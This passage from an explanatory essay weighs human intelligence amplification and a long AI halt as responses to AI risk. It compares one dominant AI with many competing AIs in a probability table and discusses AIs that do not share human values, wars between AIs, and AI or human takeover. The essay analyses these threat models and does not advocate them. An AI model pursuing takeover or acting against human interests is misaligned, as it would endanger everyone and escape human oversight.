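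The halt would have to be very long because the children would need time to grow up. If it began in 2027, and the first children from lab-grown eggs started research in about 2058 and took nine years to finish it, the halt would have to last 40 years. With a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting that long. With a 5 percent chance each year, it would have about a one-in-eight chance. Ordinary people would have to maintain the halt for most of that time. Editing the genes of adult brains would be quicker if it worked, and Yudkowsky and Soares would allow AI designed for biology to speed up the research.

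According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down. But a treaty only gives people more time, and Benson-Tilsen writes in *New cause area* that "you still need an out". He guesses that finding a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the risk of extinction by about a percentage point.

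### Could amplification change what people want?

The halt-and-amplify plan assumes that people would keep their values as they became smarter. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes people as "pre-aligned" because the smartest people share everyone else's basic emotions and social motives. An amplified person would still have a human brain, whereas an AI that talks like a person may have quite different motives. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless accept that an amplified group might try to seize power. They would start with visibly kind people, raise their intelligence slowly, and place them in an institution with good incentives.

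Yudkowsky had put the danger more strongly in his 2008 chapter. He argued that the parts of the brain evolved to work together within narrow limits, and that even a change in the balance of its chemical signals can cause serious mental illness. The further a mind moves from its natural design, the greater the risk of insanity. An amplified person who turned out badly might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

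The risk that enhancement produces strange motives depends on the method. Choosing among a couple's embryos produces a child they could have had anyway, so there is little reason to expect strange motives. Hundreds of genetic edits could produce a combination of genes that no one has ever had. The risk would be highest for an emulated brain, because its owner could change it directly and run the result within hours.

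Values might also change without any change to the brain's motives. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that people who choose amplification despite public disapproval may be unusually reckless or overconfident, and may raise their children to be the same. Children who met with hostility might come to care less about the rest of society. Those who grew up as the cleverest people anywhere might stop listening to advice. If the early group formed a close community, its members could all make the same mistake. The essay compares greater ability without greater wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

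Selecting kind people is a sensible precaution, but it works only for methods that adults can use, because nobody can observe kindness in an embryo. With genetic methods, an institution would have to choose among the adults amplification had produced, and those it rejected could work for an AI company.

### One project or many?

Smarter people would face different dangers in a local takeoff than in a competitive one. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky attributed the difference to how many projects have to succeed. If the first AI to pass some threshold determines everyone's future, only one project has to make its AI safe, but it must do so on its first attempt and before a less careful rival reaches the threshold. If many AIs advance together and a bad one can do only limited damage, most of them have to be safe. If any bad AI can destroy everyone, all of them have to be safe, which he considered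 hopeless because a bad one would eventually appear.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer having many AIs to having one dominant AI. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single dominant AI would then have a 10 percent chance of being on humanity's side, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be. People might survive by joining a coalition with those AIs, as small countries do with other countries. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that long wars between AIs could kill people who weren't targets, and that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on one AI might be safer.

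Their preference depends on how many AIs must be safe for a good outcome. The table gives the chance of that outcome with ten AIs, if each is safe or unsafe independently of the others.

| Chance that each AI is safe | One dominant AI | Ten AIs, one safe AI is enough | Ten AIs, at least six must be safe | Ten AIs, all must be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.01% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
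| 95% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 60% |

Having many AIs is therefore much safer if one good AI can protect everyone, and much more dangerous if one bad AI can ruin everything. In practice the AIs would not be independent, because companies that copy each other's training methods would tend to copy the same flaws. If all ten AIs were sure to succeed or fail together, having ten would be no safer or more dangerous than having one.

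In a local takeoff, the outcome depends mostly on the values and care of a single project. A project that is a year ahead could spend ten months testing its AI and still be in front, but nobody outside could force it to. If the project succeeded in controlling its AI, its leaders might use the AI to rule everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this risk of "human takeover" alongside the better-known risk of takeover by AI.

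Amplified people would do the most good in a local takeoff if they worked inside the leading project or in a body with the power to stop it. Even a few might be enough, because a small number of people would decide whether the AI was safe to run. They would be able to tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. But if they were loyal to a leader who wanted power, their ability would make a human takeover more likely to succeed.

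In a competitive takeoff, one project's caution matters less. A company that spends a month on extra tests when its rivals are two weeks behind loses its lead, so even careful companies have a reason to cut corners. Safety then depends mostly on institutions that bind every company, such as laws, inspections and treaties. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* points out that designing these institutions is also a hard intellectual task, which smarter people would do better. Smarter researchers could also help by developing safety methods that take so little time and money that no company would lose its place by using them.

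A brilliant minority would have less influence here, because legislators and the public also have to understand the danger and agree on what to do. Amplification would have to reach regulators and negotiators in many countries, as well as the laboratories. AI tools are the only kind likely to reach anyone in time, and the companies that build them use the best ones first.
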